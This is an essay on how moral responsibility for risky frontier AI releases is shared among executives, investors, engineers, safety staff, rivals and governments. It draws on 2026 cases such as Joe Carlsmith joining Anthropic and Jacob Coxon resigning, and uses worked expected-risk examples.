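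They also can't claim they saw no use for more time. In September, Amodei said that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay he published that day, calls building the technology too fast "reckless". A leader who believes this needs a very good reason for each month he doesn't wait.

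A chief executive may reply that if he slows down, the board will replace him with someone who won't. That is sometimes true of a hired manager, but it is less convincing from founders, who usually have influence over the board and can afford to lose their jobs. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly. Wealth on that scale leaves them free to refuse a launch, though it also gives them a motive to approve one. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Those decisions count in its leaders' favour and also show that they had some choice.

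Investors can make a careful leader's job much harder. Suppose a fund has put $50 million into Company A. It expects its stake to gain $20 million if the company releases now and avoids disaster, but only $15 million if the company waits three months. In a disaster, the fund loses its $50 million and no more.

| | Chance of disaster | Fund's expected gain | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2% | $18.6 million | 20 |
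| Release after three months | 0.5% | $14.7 million | 5 |

An investment fund does better if the company it backs rushes, because the fund can't lose more than its stake however many people die. If the fund makes its next payment conditional on a March launch, it helps choose the date and shares the blame for it. A pensioner who buys a few shares from another shareholder gives the company no money and has almost no influence. She can still vote against directors who ignore safety, and if the company warned of extinction in its prospectus, she can't claim that she wasn't told.

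### Engineers and safety staff

An engineer whom Company A could replace in a month makes little difference by refusing to work on the release. On Kutz's account, she still takes part in the release if she stays, but the fact that she is easy to replace is a good reason to blame her much less than the chief executive.

Replaceability is a weaker defence for engineers as a group. Suppose Company A has 40 engineers who understand the product. It could replace one of them in a month but would need a year to replace 20, so half of them together could stop the launch. An engineer who thinks the release is reckless should therefore at least find out whether her colleagues agree. The July petition for a slowdown, which more than 1,300 employees supported by Nolan's later count, was a step in this direction. An engineer may also have noticed a flaw that her replacement would miss, in which case she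 is not replaceable in the way that matters most.

Safety staff have a different problem. Their work makes the product less dangerous, but their presence can also persuade a board, a regulator or the public that it is safe enough to release. Suppose that without its head of safety, Company A's product would carry a 2.5% risk. She cuts this to 2%, and because the directors trust her, they are certain to release now. Without her, they might have been nervous enough to wait three months and release at 0.5%. If the chance of that was *w*, the risk without her would have been

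2.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 2.5 − 2*w*.

This equals 2 when *w* is 25%. If the board was more likely than that to wait without her, she has made the public less safe, even though her technical work was good. (This leaves out the rival, who might have launched during the delay.)

She can avoid much of this danger by controlling what she endorses. If she thinks a 2% risk is too high, she can say so in writing, refuse to sign the safety report, and insist that the company not quote her in its publicity. She would still be helping the company, but without making it look safer than it is.

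### Rivals and governments

Each company in a race is also a rival to the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" and points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The leader has some grounds to complain about the pace, but the other companies are trying to catch up with it.

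A rival is to blame for its own reckless release and for pressure it creates unfairly, such as by announcing a false launch date to panic its competitors, but not merely for making a better product. A company can also exaggerate the threat from rivals on its own. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He thought this paranoia could help justify pushing ahead.

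Governments have a responsibility that no company has, because only they can make everyone slow down at once. If officials know about a serious danger, could limit it without giving up too much, and choose not to, they fail the people they are supposed to protect. Curi and colleagues reported in September that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding rules on AI. The administration's stated reason was fear of losing to China, and how much blame it deserves depends on how strong that reason is.

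Responsibility is also spread among many lawmakers. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that after Coxon resigned, Senator Ted Cruz called his posts "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause development. Congress had not passed such a law by December. A senator can't pass a law alone, but she can hold hearings and publish a draft bill, so her colleagues' inaction doesn't excuse her own.

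When a government fails to regulate a dangerous technology, it shares the blame with the companies that release it. If a town has no speed limit, a driver who races past the school is still reckless, and the council is also at fault. A company that hides what it knows about a danger from officials who could have acted on it can increase its own blame and reduce the government's.

### Carlsmith joins and Coxon leaves

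Two AI researchers made opposite decisions about working at Anthropic, although both thought that the technology might destroy humanity.

| | Joe Carlsmith | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Joined in November 2025 | Resigned in September 2026 |
| Work | Helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models | Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data |
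| View of Anthropic | Probably does more good than harm | Not acting responsibly |
| Shares in Anthropic | Planned to accept them for now | Left before he owned any |
| What the world should do | Enforce limits on every developer | Consider costly measures such as a temporary ban on more capable models |

Carlsmith thought the job at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help. Anthropic writes a constitution describing how Claude should think and behave, and he believed his background in philosophy suited him to work on it. After years of writing about AI from a distance, he also wanted to see how a leading developer operates.

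Carlsmith thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do good things that only a leading developer can do, such as sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour in its models and setting an example of careful testing. He guessed that these benefits outweighed the harm it did by speeding up the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. But he didn't think this settled whether he should join. A person's own work can do good even inside a harmful organisation, and he thought he knew people whose work did.

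He wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that its employees should face this. He also gave some weight to the objection that his own work would do little good, since the main danger may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, however well they are written.

The strongest reply to Carlsmith draws on his own wariness of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing if this would cripple it commercially. The decisions that matter most, such as whether to drop out of the race, are likely to be the most expensive. Three months after he joined, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. This makes his guess about the company look more optimistic, though it doesn't prove that he was wrong to join, because his own work might be useful whatever the company does.

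Coxon, who had worked in pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan, he complained that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but kept racing because they distrusted their rivals. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake.

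Coxon's critics can answer that he was condemning Anthropic for something it might do later. He had been there for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". That fear is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence against Anthropic than proof of a skipped safety test would be. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. This is a little unfair to Coxon, who had suggested a temporary ban.

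He probably had little influence to give up by leaving; otherwise, its loss would be a better objection to his departure. Pretraining makes models more capable, so he stopped helping with the part of the work he feared, whereas a safety researcher who left would have taken away some protection. Leaving also had an effect that staying would not have had. Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed parts of his account while still working at Anthropic, and his first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count.

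Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to paddo, this "cost nothing and changed nothing", since Amodei meant to keep building. That was a fair suspicion in September. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is some evidence against it, although nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation caused the delay.

### Rationalisation and equity

Carlsmith's critics may suspect him of rationalising. The belief that "it will happen anyway, so it had better be us" is convenient for someone with an attractive job offer, and people at every AI company can say the same. Convenience doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to check whether the argument would ever imply that someone should leave their company.

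Carlsmith does well on part of this check. He had published his main views about the danger before Anthropic hired him. He also listed ways the job might distort his thinking, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if it kept him from writing publicly as he wished. But he didn't say what changes to Anthropic's safety policies, or how dangerous a release, would make him resign. Saunders advises companies to write down in advance what would make them leave the race, which would be good advice for employees too.

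Employees' financial interests make the check harder. AI companies often pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which employees usually own outright only after staying for a certain time. Someone who holds equity loses money if the company puts safety first and its value falls. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable with this, he acknowledged the conflict of interest. He planned to take the equity for now and keep the decision under review. His reasons included being able to give money away, but also his family, his security and his freedom to choose later work.

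Some employees promise most of their equity to charity. That removes much of the selfish motive but not the whole conflict of interest, because a donor who hopes to save thousands of lives with her shares still wants the price to rise, and may feel less guilty about wanting it. Some people think equity biases employees less than working all day among friends who believe in the company does. They may be right, but the company would then have two sources of bias to deal with. Paying cash instead of equity to the people who judge whether a model is safe would remove at least one of them.

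Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the company's power. Axios notes that he still had equity in OpenAI, so in principle he could profit from damage to Anthropic, its main competitor. But he attacked OpenAI just as strongly, so this is a poor explanation of his conduct.

### When staying is complicity and leaving is only clean hands

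Suppose a safety engineer at Company A is convinced that a 2% risk is unjustifiable, and the board overrules her. If she signs the report anyway and helps with the launch, she is complicit. If she refuses to sign, tells the directors why, and stays to build the alarm system that would cut the risk to 1.5%, it would be strange to blame her for that work, because it reduces the harm of a decision she has openly opposed.

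An employee's position gets worse if she objects at every launch and nothing changes. Her objections can become part of the routine, and the company may even boast that it employs people who disagree with it. She should ask what she has prevented in the past year. If she can't name anything, she is probably staying for some other reason.

A staff member who resigns stops contributing to the danger, but she doesn't undo what she has already contributed. Resigning does not remove the models that Coxon helped to train, for example. Someone who has helped to create a danger owes more than her resignation. At the least, she should warn the people exposed to it if she knows something they don't. If she leaves without a word and a less careful person takes over, she is no longer taking part, but the public is no safer.

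Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Gizmodo reported that he hoped to explore a poetry degree. He had described the pressure in public, and nobody has to spend their life campaigning against a former employer. Whether he owed more depends on whether he knew of a specific danger that outsiders didn't.

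### Whether it is fair to stigmatise the work

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". Some critics go further and want to make work at these companies shameful, so that talented people refuse to do it. Newport condemned Anthropic after Hubinger's post, which he found more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

There is a serious case for stigmatizing work at AI companies. These companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find other work, and disapproval can put pressure on those researchers long before a legislature acts. By Amodei's own account, rivals copy the practices that win over candidates, which suggests that stigma might work. If good candidates began turning down every company because of the race, all the companies would have a reason to notice.

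The main practical objection to stigma is that it works best on people with a conscience. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 40 of whom worry about the danger. Public disapproval leads half of them to leave, but only a tenth of the others. The company loses 26 people, which may slow it down, but the share of its researchers who worry falls from 40% to 27%. Whether this makes the public safer depends on how much the company needed the people who left and whom it hires next.

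Stigma is also unfair to some employees. Blame should depend on what a person does and why, but stigma attaches to everyone at the company. It would treat a researcher who speeds up training for the money the same as one who spends her time looking for reasons to stop a launch. Critics can avoid this by condemning particular work, such as making models more capable as fast as possible, and asking the people who do it to defend it in public. Harassing employees or their families would be wrong whatever they work on.

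Critics should be especially careful when criticizing candid people. Hubinger said in public what colleagues, by Coxon's account, said only in private. He may deserve criticism for staying at a company that he thinks has no clear plan for controlling superintelligence. But if critics are harder on him than on executives who share his fears and keep quiet, other employees will learn to keep quiet too, and the public will know less about the risks companies are taking with people's lives.
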